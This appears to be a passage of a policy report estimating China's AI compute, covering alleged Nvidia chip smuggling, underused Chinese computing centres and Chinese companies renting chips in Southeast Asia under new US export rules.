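The weakest number is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have noticed about a quarter of all diversion, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%. Two cases, including Supermicro, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling.

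The second big case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

New cases can change these models' estimates substantially. When the Supermicro charges became public, Zakaria raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A larger allegation followed in November 2026. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* relays a report by The Information that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is true, this one network helped move more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's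 list combined.

The published models roughly agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. An error in the assumed number of dealers or their sales would affect all three.

Customs records offer a more independent check. According to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips.

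The gap in the trade figures is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when one doesn't count goods that pass through a free-trade zone. The 100,000 chips also can't be added to the model's total, since they may be the same ones that appear in the court cases. Still, the gap makes an estimate as low as 25,000 for the whole country harder to defend.

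There is less evidence about 2026. The aggregator Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chip were selling in China for about 7 million yuan, roughly double the price in late 2025. That suggests supply tightened after the Supermicro prosecution, though strong demand could also have pushed prices up. Smuggling still continued that year. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that on 15 October, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers that had been declared as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers.

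### A restricted rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg used loan documents to find restricted chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. The chips were from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and shipping Blackwell chips to China without a US licence has always been illegal. The Straits Times published the investigation as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang founded Megaspeed and has ties to several companies that invested in the site.

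A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered a server rack as collateral. The bank's filings with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters looked it up in a public warranty database, which gave a model name and showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. The model was a GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

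Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. On 30 November it said it had traced the serial number to a customer in Malaysia, to whom it had legally shipped the rack as a sample in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had the necessary export permits and a signed promise that the rack would not go to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has asked the customer, whom it still hasn't named, for an explanation.

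This is much better evidence than the Xinjiang approvals. A planning document lists equipment that a company hopes to buy, whereas a lender wants existing collateral that it could seize. The manufacturer has also confirmed that the rack was real and had left its possession. The rack's use is still unknown.

The amounts in the filings are small. If a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the rack comes to 180 H100e. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed a Blackwell server and 32 H200 servers, which would hold 256 H200s at the usual eight per server. A third, Shanghai Longjie, pledged servers with restricted Hopper chips for a loan of 200 million yuan. The filings cover only equipment pledged as collateral, so the site may hold much more.

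Local media say the project is designed for up to 800,000 servers. With eight AI chips in each, it would need 6.4 million chips, more than the highest recent estimate of China's entire AI compute. Either most of the servers would be ordinary ones or the figure is promotional. The construction plans are more informative. The Straits Times reports that they call for a ratio of computing power to energy that would be extremely hard to achieve with Chinese chips. But this is evidence only of what the developers intended, and it has the same limits as the documents from Yiwu.

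### Where the trail breaks

The rack's history shows why smuggled chips are hard to locate. Gigabyte's records ended with a buyer in Malaysia, and the Chinese records began with a borrower in Shanghai. Reporters could connect the two only because the bank had recorded a serial number. Kezhan's documents for its 32 H200 servers listed no serial numbers, so outsiders can't easily trace those servers.

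Smugglers also try to hide where the servers go. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the servers went to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, where people relabelled them and sent them on. In *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Jacobs describes thousands of dummy servers that the group allegedly made to fill warehouse space. Sales records would have shown a seemingly legitimate order, and a careless inspector might have mistaken the dummies for the real servers. Customs labels can be just as misleading. In May 2025, Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a chassis but normal for a server with eight Hopper chips.

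Many orders are too small to attract attention. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. By Epoch AI's formula, 300 H100s need less than 0.4 MW. An existing office building or university could often supply that much power without new cooling equipment that might be visible in satellite images.

The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records for such purchases. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in the half-year to January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars for other things. C4ADS also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China, together worth $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. That total is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate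 the true volume.

Buyers have their own reasons to keep quiet. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, and a Chinese company that admits to holding diverted chips risks the same. Particle.news reports that many Chinese technology companies now rent restricted servers to keep them off their own books, so a list of server owners would omit those companies.

It has also become harder for outsiders to tell whether a chip was smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the United States now allows sales of the H200 to China case by case, and that Beijing made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. An H200 in a desert data centre would have been strong evidence of smuggling in July 2025, but an analyst who finds one today needs to know when it arrived and who bought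 it.

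## Computing centres that stand idle

A year after officials approved the Yiwu compound, less than a tenth of its planned capacity was in use. Many computing centres elsewhere in China have also stood partly empty, for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Local governments, state companies and private investors rushed to build them in 2023 and 2024, often before they had customers. Large data centres with few working chips can mislead anyone trying to map China's AI compute.

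### How the building wave began

According to a Reuters review of government procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), state investment in computing centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The state invested another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, counts 458 tenders for AI computing centres in 2024 and mentions a single county in Shandong that planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan on one.

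Local officials had targets for investment, racks and petaflops, and they could meet all three without finding a customer. They also offered construction subsidies and vouchers for computing time. According to *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), the money attracted investors who knew little about the business and hoped to profit from renting out chips. Some were listed companies from unrelated industries, and several of those have since reported growing losses.

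A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders expected the government and state-owned firms to become their customers. Study Times (2026), the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, describes local governments buying chips early to secure an "admission ticket" to the industry, without considering who would use them. Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Centre, a government institute, warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans (Che 2024, *Tech war*).

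Demand then changed. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026) points out that local governments had planned for companies that would train large models, but most companies turned out to need only to adapt and run existing ones. That work needs good software and often a location near users, which a remote centre full of unfamiliar chips can't offer.

Eleven data-centre projects were cancelled in 2023, and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. By then the state planning agency was reviewing the whole sector and had banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. The industry ministry was also working with the state telecom companies on a platform to sell spare capacity, with a target of linking public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

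### What "unused" means

Reuters' four sources put utilisation at around 20 to 30%, but the report doesn't define the term. 心智观察所 lists five things that people in the industry may mean by it: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the capacity earns money. The published figures measure different things:

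| Figure | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4%, June 2026 | Racks with equipment in them | Computing facilities of all kinds in China |
| About 76% | Racks with equipment in them | The Horinger New Area |
| 36.8%, 2025 | Chip-hours used, out of chip-hours supplied | An unspecified set of AI chips |
| Under 30%, 2026 | Share of rated speed that becomes useful work | AI computing centres |
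| 92% | Capacity booked | One site in Shenzhen |

*我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports that the industry ministry announced the national rack figure in July 2026. That figure is compatible with the much lower usage figures, since a rack counts as occupied even if its servers are idle all day.

The under-30% figure comes from Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, who multiplies two averages. Chips run at about 60% of the speed they should and have work to do about half the time, which gives 30%. 科技四少 concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing power is wasted, but that reads too much into the number, because by Zhang's formula a centre whose chips worked around the clock at that speed would still score only 60%.

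The 36.8% figure is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT divided the 1.4 billion chip-hours used in 2025 by the 3.8 billion supplied. A year has 8,760 hours, so only about 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours. China has bought about 1.5 million H20s alone, so CAICT's figure must leave out most of the country's AI chips, probably including those in the large internet companies' own clusters.

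Corvino's national total depends on a similar figure, his assumption that 20% of the chips are working. Assuming 36.8% instead lowers the total from 2.8 million H100e to 1.5 million. Neither percentage is a safe basis for a national total if the published rates mainly describe the emptier centres.

The most dramatic claim, which JPMorgan repeated in a report, is that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. 心智观察所 objects that this lumps AI centres together with ordinary data centres and supercomputers. The claim may also be a misreading of the utilisation figures. If chips are busy 20% of the time, 80% of their capacity is unused, but that doesn't mean 80% of data centres are idle.

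### A shortage alongside the glut

By late 2026, good AI chips were scarce. 聯合新聞網's *量價齊升 陸算力租賃Q1業績狂飆*, a Taiwanese report from that spring, says the price of a one-year H100 rental had risen nearly 40% in six months. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle. One leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because its computing capacity was nearly exhausted, according to the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026).

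The same article says that more than 60% of China's AI compute is idle, based on the 2025 figure of 36.8%. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, uses the same figure and contrasts it with a 1% vacancy rate in North American data centres. That comparison is unfair because vacancy measures unused space, not how busy the chips are. The matching Chinese figure would be the 28.6% of racks without equipment, which is still high.

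No national figures that are comparable over time show whether idleness has fallen. The official total of AI compute grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. If the share in use had stayed the same, the amounts in use and idle would both have grown 2.8-fold, so rapidly rising demand doesn't prove that the glut has gone.

Idleness has clearly fallen in some places, though. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips run at close to full load, while most centres with lesser-known brands stand idle. The better centres with around a thousand chips reach 60 to 85% utilisation, compared with 25 to 45% at most centres of that size that are state-owned or in western China.

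郭's figures for the largest clusters are harder to reconcile with the claim of full load. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more generally have equipment in over 70% of their racks, but their servers are only 25 to 40% utilised. Customers may have reserved chips that they don't keep busy, or 郭 may have taken the two claims from sources with different definitions.

Compute and demand are also unevenly matched across regions. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI compute but only an estimated 11% of demand, while the east has 55.9% of the compute and 74% of demand. CAICT's 2026 survey found rack occupancy above 75% in only seven provinces, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*. The 76% that Epoch AI uses for Horinger would therefore be high for most of China.

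The Shenzhen site shows how little outsiders can learn from a booking rate. AI Newspaper Today's *China Powers Up First 10,000-Chip AI Supercluster*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that nearly 50 organisations have signed framework agreements covering 92% of the site's 14,000 petaflops. These agreements may not commit the customers to a particular number of hours. If the customers share the capacity evenly, each has the equivalent of about 260 H100s, which is far too few for frontier training. Unless one customer has most of the capacity, the site could be fully booked and still be irrelevant to the search for China's next leading model.

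### Four kinds of idle centre

A computing centre may stand idle because it lacks equipment, chips, customers or a way to make its chips work together. These shortages look different in overhead images, and some are much easier to fix than others.

| Kind | What an image shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | A building with little or no cooling equipment | Nearly everything, often including money |
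| Powered hall without chips | Cooling units, generators and a substation, with most fans still | Chips |
| Installed chips without customers | A finished site, perhaps with some fans turning | Customers, and often usable software |
| Small or mixed clusters | An ordinary working data centre, or no distinctive building at all | Enough matching chips in one place |

Shi Ke, a member of China's national political advisory body, warned early in 2026 that computing centres could become empty shells, or "digital unfinished buildings". Many projects were cancelled before even a shell was built, but their approvals and press releases can stay online for years.

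赛格大道 describes a powered hall at an unnamed western park. It has room for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but less than 20% of its racks contain equipment, and the operator is losing tens of millions of yuan a year.

Centres that lack equipment often lack customers too. One centre in a western city was planned for about a thousand chips. Less than half of its racks had equipment, and the installed servers were less than 30% utilised, so under 15% of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

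Small or mixed clusters may be busy but useless for frontier training. At the end of June 2026, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips, according to AFPBB News' *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に*. It has more than 500 AI computing centres in all, so about nine in ten are below that size. CAICT (2025) considers 10,000 high-end chips necessary to train a large foundation model, and recommends the smaller centres for running models, adapting them, or training models with up to roughly ten billion parameters.

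That threshold is too strict to use as a filter, since 2,000 H800s would have been enough for DeepSeek's V3. But those chips would all be the same model, whereas many local centres have a mixture. Che reports that different brands of Chinese chip are hard to combine, especially in clusters of more than 10,000. Joining separate centres over a network adds problems, and pooling their capacity for sale doesn't turn them into one training cluster.

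### What idle centres do to a map

An analyst could mistakenly count a site as a source of AI compute when it has few chips or none. The western hall, for example, has places for 100,000 chips but holds fewer than 20,000. An analyst who saw a few fans turning and applied Horinger's 76% occupancy would credit it with 76,000. Epoch AI hasn't listed this hall, and its cautious rules for counting a building as operational would help only if no fans were turning.

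Halls like this can be very large. In September 2026, the price-reporting firm SMM described a data centre in southern China that was advertising space in two finished buildings with 8,000 cabinets. The operator could raise the power of each cabinet to 20 kW. If it did this for every cabinet, the two buildings would support 160 MW, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's running buildings at Horinger. The advertisement doesn't show that the buildings contain any AI chips.

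Idle chips also make the official totals overstate how much computing power China is using. The ministry's figure for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS. This time the announcement specifies 16-bit numbers, so the total equals the rated speed of about 2.2 million H100s. An idle chip in a county computing centre adds as much to that total as an identical one at Alibaba. It is right to count idle chips when estimating what China could do with its hardware, but many of them are brands that frontier developers have avoided.

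Idle centres also make active sites harder to pick out. Besides the 500 or more centres in use, nearly 400 more are planned or under construction. A developer training a frontier model needs one good cluster, which may stand among similar buildings with half-empty racks. Outsiders could narrow the search with the list of 52 large facilities, but the ministry announced only the number.

Signs of heat and cooling can distinguish an idle computing centre from one running near capacity. If a building's fans are still and its cooling towers give off no vapour in repeated images, it is probably empty or switched off. Operators have a strong incentive to use expensive chips as much as they can, as an official from a Chinese power company says in AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles*. Months of inactivity at a large site would therefore suggest a lack of chips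 or customers.

Partial use is much harder to judge from outside. A hall running a fifth of its servers at full load may need about as much cooling as one running all of them lightly. An image may also catch a well-used cluster between jobs. Caixin Global (2026) reports that data centres' utilisation varies from 10 to 80% and is too opaque even for China's grid planners to work with. Regular electricity readings for individual sites would help a lot, but the figures published for Ulanqab cover the whole city.

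Chinese officials can monitor the centres better than outsiders can. Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a live database covered 70% of the country's computing resources and showed the National Data Administration each centre's running status, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The state can direct much less computing power than it can monitor. At the end of 2025, its national platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could assign work to only 110,000 petaflops, or 7% of the official total, by the figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*.

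### How an idle centre can fill up

An idle site should stay on the map because it may be used later. A new data centre usually takes two to three years to build, according to 郭, and a substation takes three to five, according to Caixin Global. A hall that already has power and cooling needs only servers, which take about three months to install by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The main obstacle is chip supply. 赛格大道 puts demand for Chinese-made AI chips at over 4.2 million a year and the output of the main production line at about 2.6 million. More production or more legal imports could fill many of these halls without any new construction visible in satellite images.

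Centres that already have chips can change even faster. Economic Daily describes one project whose staff didn't know the chips' software well and left most of the capacity unused. After the manufacturer's engineers came on site to tune the system, utilisation rose above 80%. An analyst looking at overhead images might have noticed more fans turning, but couldn't have told who had started using the chips or why.

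Chips can also be moved after they are installed. SMM's September report mentions a customer who wanted to rent Ascend servers for three years on condition that the servers be moved to a data centre in eastern China. If such deals are common, some of the chips in half-empty western data centres will end up in the east, and a map based on original deliveries will overcount chips in the west and undercount them in the east.

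## Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand: Chinese AI compute abroad

Many of the chips that Chinese developers use are outside China. Until November 2026, a company in Beijing could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and use them remotely, even though export controls stopped it from buying them. Estimates from autumn 2026 put chips rented abroad at between a fifth and a quarter of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. These chips probably matter more for frontier training than that share suggests, and outsiders know the location of a larger share of them than of the chips on the mainland.

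### Renting, leasing and working through others

The simplest arrangement is to rent servers from a foreign data centre. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal article from June 2025, describes a Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, roughly enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3. Its engineers spent over eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program. Four of them then flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to bring the finished model back to China.

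The developer had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its sellers began to audit the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, and the developer registered one. The data centre's customer list would have shown a Singaporean company and then a Malaysian one, although the same Chinese developer was behind both.

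Larger companies lease whole clusters for years. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Those chips equal about 37,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's whole Zhangbei campus. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

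Other arrangements put an intermediary between the Chinese user and the American supplier. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026 and rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, another Wall Street Journal article published in Mint. Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

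One company can therefore own the building, another the chips in a hall, and a third use those chips. This is common in the region. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports a finding by the investment bank Natixis that 84% of data centres there rent out space for other companies' equipment.

### What American law allowed, and what changed

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether it covered a Malaysian company that bought the chips for itself and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. BIS's earlier guidance on cloud computing suggested that it did not. BIS had advised that cloud services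 fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to its user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 could have forced foreign buyers of American chips to deny Chinese users access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which the US had never enforced. It warned American companies to act against customers using their chips to train Chinese models, but rental continued openly. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment still described the rental arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit.

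Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a value of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. In about five months, a cluster just below the limit could still supply the chip-hours needed to train DeepSeek's V3, but not a much larger model.

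The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Providers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS adds together data centres that share work and counts access through intermediaries. A foreign company can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and then supplying it to a Chinese company, because that also needs a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

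The rule has two obvious gaps. It exempts chips that only run "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this.

The legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS now says its 2023 rule covered such rentals from the start, which would make years of openly reported leases illegal. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant this power. The House had passed the bill, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted.

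### ByteDance and its neighbours in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has more compute rented by Chinese tenants than any other known location. ChinaTalk analysed Epoch AI's data on foreign sites with probable Chinese tenants and found that three sites in Johor had 94% of the compute. The data-centre company DayOne runs two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the remaining 6% is at a site of the American cloud company Oracle on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore.

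ByteDance is probably the main tenant. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which fits ByteDance and hardly any other company. Natixis also cites reports that ByteDance is the largest tenant at both DayOne and Bridge. This evidence is much stronger than Epoch AI's evidence that ByteDance is at the VNET campus in Ulanqab, but it covers each operator's whole business rather than a particular hall.

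ByteDance also rents from Oracle. According to SemiAnalysis, it is Oracle's largest customer, and their biggest joint cluster, somewhere in Southeast Asia, was due to reach the equivalent of roughly 250,000 Nvidia B300s in the summer of 2026. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 625,000 H100e, two and a half times the combined total of the three mapped sites on the Chinese mainland. Oracle's own site in Batam is far too small for the cluster, so if it is at one of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, it has to be in Johor, in a building that belongs to another company. But the forecast was rough, and nobody has publicly matched the cluster to a building.

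Some Chinese companies want their own data centres abroad. Alibaba's cloud business has six in Malaysia, three of them in Johor, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays Deutsche Welle. Documents that the House of Representatives released in November 2026 show that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk estimates that approval would have roughly doubled China's rented compute.

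### The move of training abroad after April 2025

None of this shows what the tenants do with the chips. The most direct account is a Financial Times report, summarised by TechSpot. People with direct knowledge told the newspaper that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. They said training had moved abroad steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20.

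The account makes commercial sense. With the H20 cut off, a company that wanted more Nvidia chips had to rent them, buy them from smugglers or wait. Meanwhile, it could run inference on Chinese chips at home, a division of work that TechSpot describes as increasingly common. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips and could keep training in China.

The sources are anonymous, though, and say that only portions of the large training runs took place abroad. Those portions could be anything from most of the computation to late adjustments to a nearly finished model.

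More recently, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk. The developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, but it's impossible to tell which from the models, so the finding doesn't prove that the training happened abroad.

### Moonshot: Thailand in July, Indonesia in November

The clearest public allegation about a single model concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot. In July 2026 the White House accused it of secretly using servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model, according to the Thai article *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (MGR Online, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from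 the American developer Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless and said that China respects and protects intellectual property. His statement addressed the charge of copying more directly than the one about servers. Some analysts doubted that distillation could explain K3, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and Fable had only recently become available to the public. If they are right, Moonshot needed a lot of computing power, though not necessarily in Thailand.

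The US government may have good evidence, but the public allegation includes only a country and a type of server, too little to identify a building. It is also unclear whether using such servers would have been illegal in July. If Moonshot owned them through a front company, whoever exported them probably broke the law. If it rented them from a genuine foreign owner, the legality depends on whether BIS is right about its 2023 rule.

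By November Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million for access to a cluster of Nvidia B300s in Indonesia, through a Southeast Asian "neocloud", a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Moonshot was willing to pay half in advance, when 15% is typical, so it evidently wanted the chips badly. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, $150 million would have paid for about 1,900 chips, or six times the limit for a licence. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Moonshot walked away after the new American rule came out.

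Moonshot had also looked for compute in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC, describes talks with at least one operator about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference but also asked about training.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Published estimates of rented compute differ by a factor of 13, mostly because they count different things.

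King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates an upper limit on that amount by subtracting from total chip sales. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves 16 million, and removing the data centres that serve leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million. After further deductions, King estimates that about 9 million were available for anyone to rent. Her lower figure of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true amount is probably close to that if the reports are accurate.

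| Estimate in 2026 | Rented compute (H100e) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower figure | 670,000 | Reported deals |
| Institute for Progress | about 1 million | All rented compute in 2026 |
| Zakaria | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Reported access, with an allowance for undiscovered access |
| ChinaTalk, November | about 1.2 million | Rented clusters that suit frontier training |
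| King, upper figure | 9 million | Everything available to rent from clouds worldwide |

The gap persists because cloud companies don't publish what their customers use. If they keep a total for Chinese customers, King knows of none that share it with the US government. Outsiders can get a lower bound by counting the deals journalists discover, and an upper bound by subtracting the chips that are definitely in use elsewhere, but they have no good way to tell where the true figure falls between the two.

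Electricity provides a rough check. SemiAnalysis had expected the big Chinese internet companies to double their overseas leases to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. If all of that powered Nvidia chips, it would support 1.6 million H100e at the H100's efficiency or 2.3 million at the B300's. Some leased halls must be unfinished or full of ordinary servers, so the leases hold less compute than this, which fits the middle three rows of the table well. The total could still be larger, because short rentals from the big American clouds may not be counted as leases.

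Natixis had the same problem when it studied data centres of all kinds. It links 32% of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China through known owners and tenants. It could not identify the tenants of nearly a third of the capacity, and if all of them were Chinese, China's share would be 63%.

Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million, according to ServerNews. That forecast is probably too high now. Rented compute matters more than its size suggests. It makes up a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's figures, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

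### Visible buildings, confidential tenants

The Johor and Batam sites gained 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, and that gain alone makes up nearly 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented compute. On the Chinese mainland, the three mapped sites hold 6 to 7% of the estimated total. The comparison somewhat overstates how much of the foreign compute has been mapped, because the estimate of rented compute probably relies on some of the same data and so would also omit any rental that nobody has noticed. But the difference is too large for this overlap to explain fully.

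Foreign operators have reasons to disclose information that a Chinese landlord can keep private. DayOne has been preparing to go public, so investors want to know where its revenue comes from. Operators in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and lenders also ask about tenants. When banks froze a $480 million loan in November because of the new rule, Natixis could report that the loan was for Nvidia hardware used by ByteDance.

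Host governments also collect information. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'* reported in March 2025 that Malaysia had set up a task force to check that Nvidia's chips stayed in its data centres. In November 2026 the country's trade minister announced that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia publishes those figures, outside analysts will no longer need to count rooftop fans or guess which chips a building holds. Thailand's Board of Investment already releases totals, and it received 27 applications for data-centre and cloud projects between 2022 and 2024, according to Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*.

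American officials can visit data centres in these countries. Mint reports that the Commerce Department had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, with one in Southeast Asia, but expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, including officers in Malaysia and Thailand. Data-centre operators tend to cooperate because they depend on American chips and fear being put on the trade blacklist. Huawei is already on that list, so it has no such reason to let inspectors into its data centre at Horinger. Visits are not infallible, since an American officer was allegedly shown the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

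A visit or a tracking device can confirm that a chip is in Johor, but its user may be anywhere. CNAS (2026) calls it "virtually impossible" to keep prohibited users from accessing such chips remotely, even when the chips' location has been verified. The operator knows which company signed the contract, but that company may be a subsidiary with a local name or a reseller with its own customers.

Because recommender systems are exempt, a cluster's workload also affects how the law treats it. ByteDance needs many chips to choose videos for its users, and it also trains some of China's best models. BIS will have to decide, site by site, which purpose a cluster serves, though the same chips can do both. Its decisions will depend largely on what applicants write in their forms.

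A company that rents compute can also change locations without anyone moving a chip. Moonshot was linked to Thailand, Europe and Indonesia within a few months. A map of where it worked might have been out of date before it was finished, even though the buildings would have stayed the same.

### How access can end

Chinese companies expected the rule. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 November that they were hurrying to secure overseas capacity. However, some Southeast Asian operators had written clauses into their contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American export controls changed.

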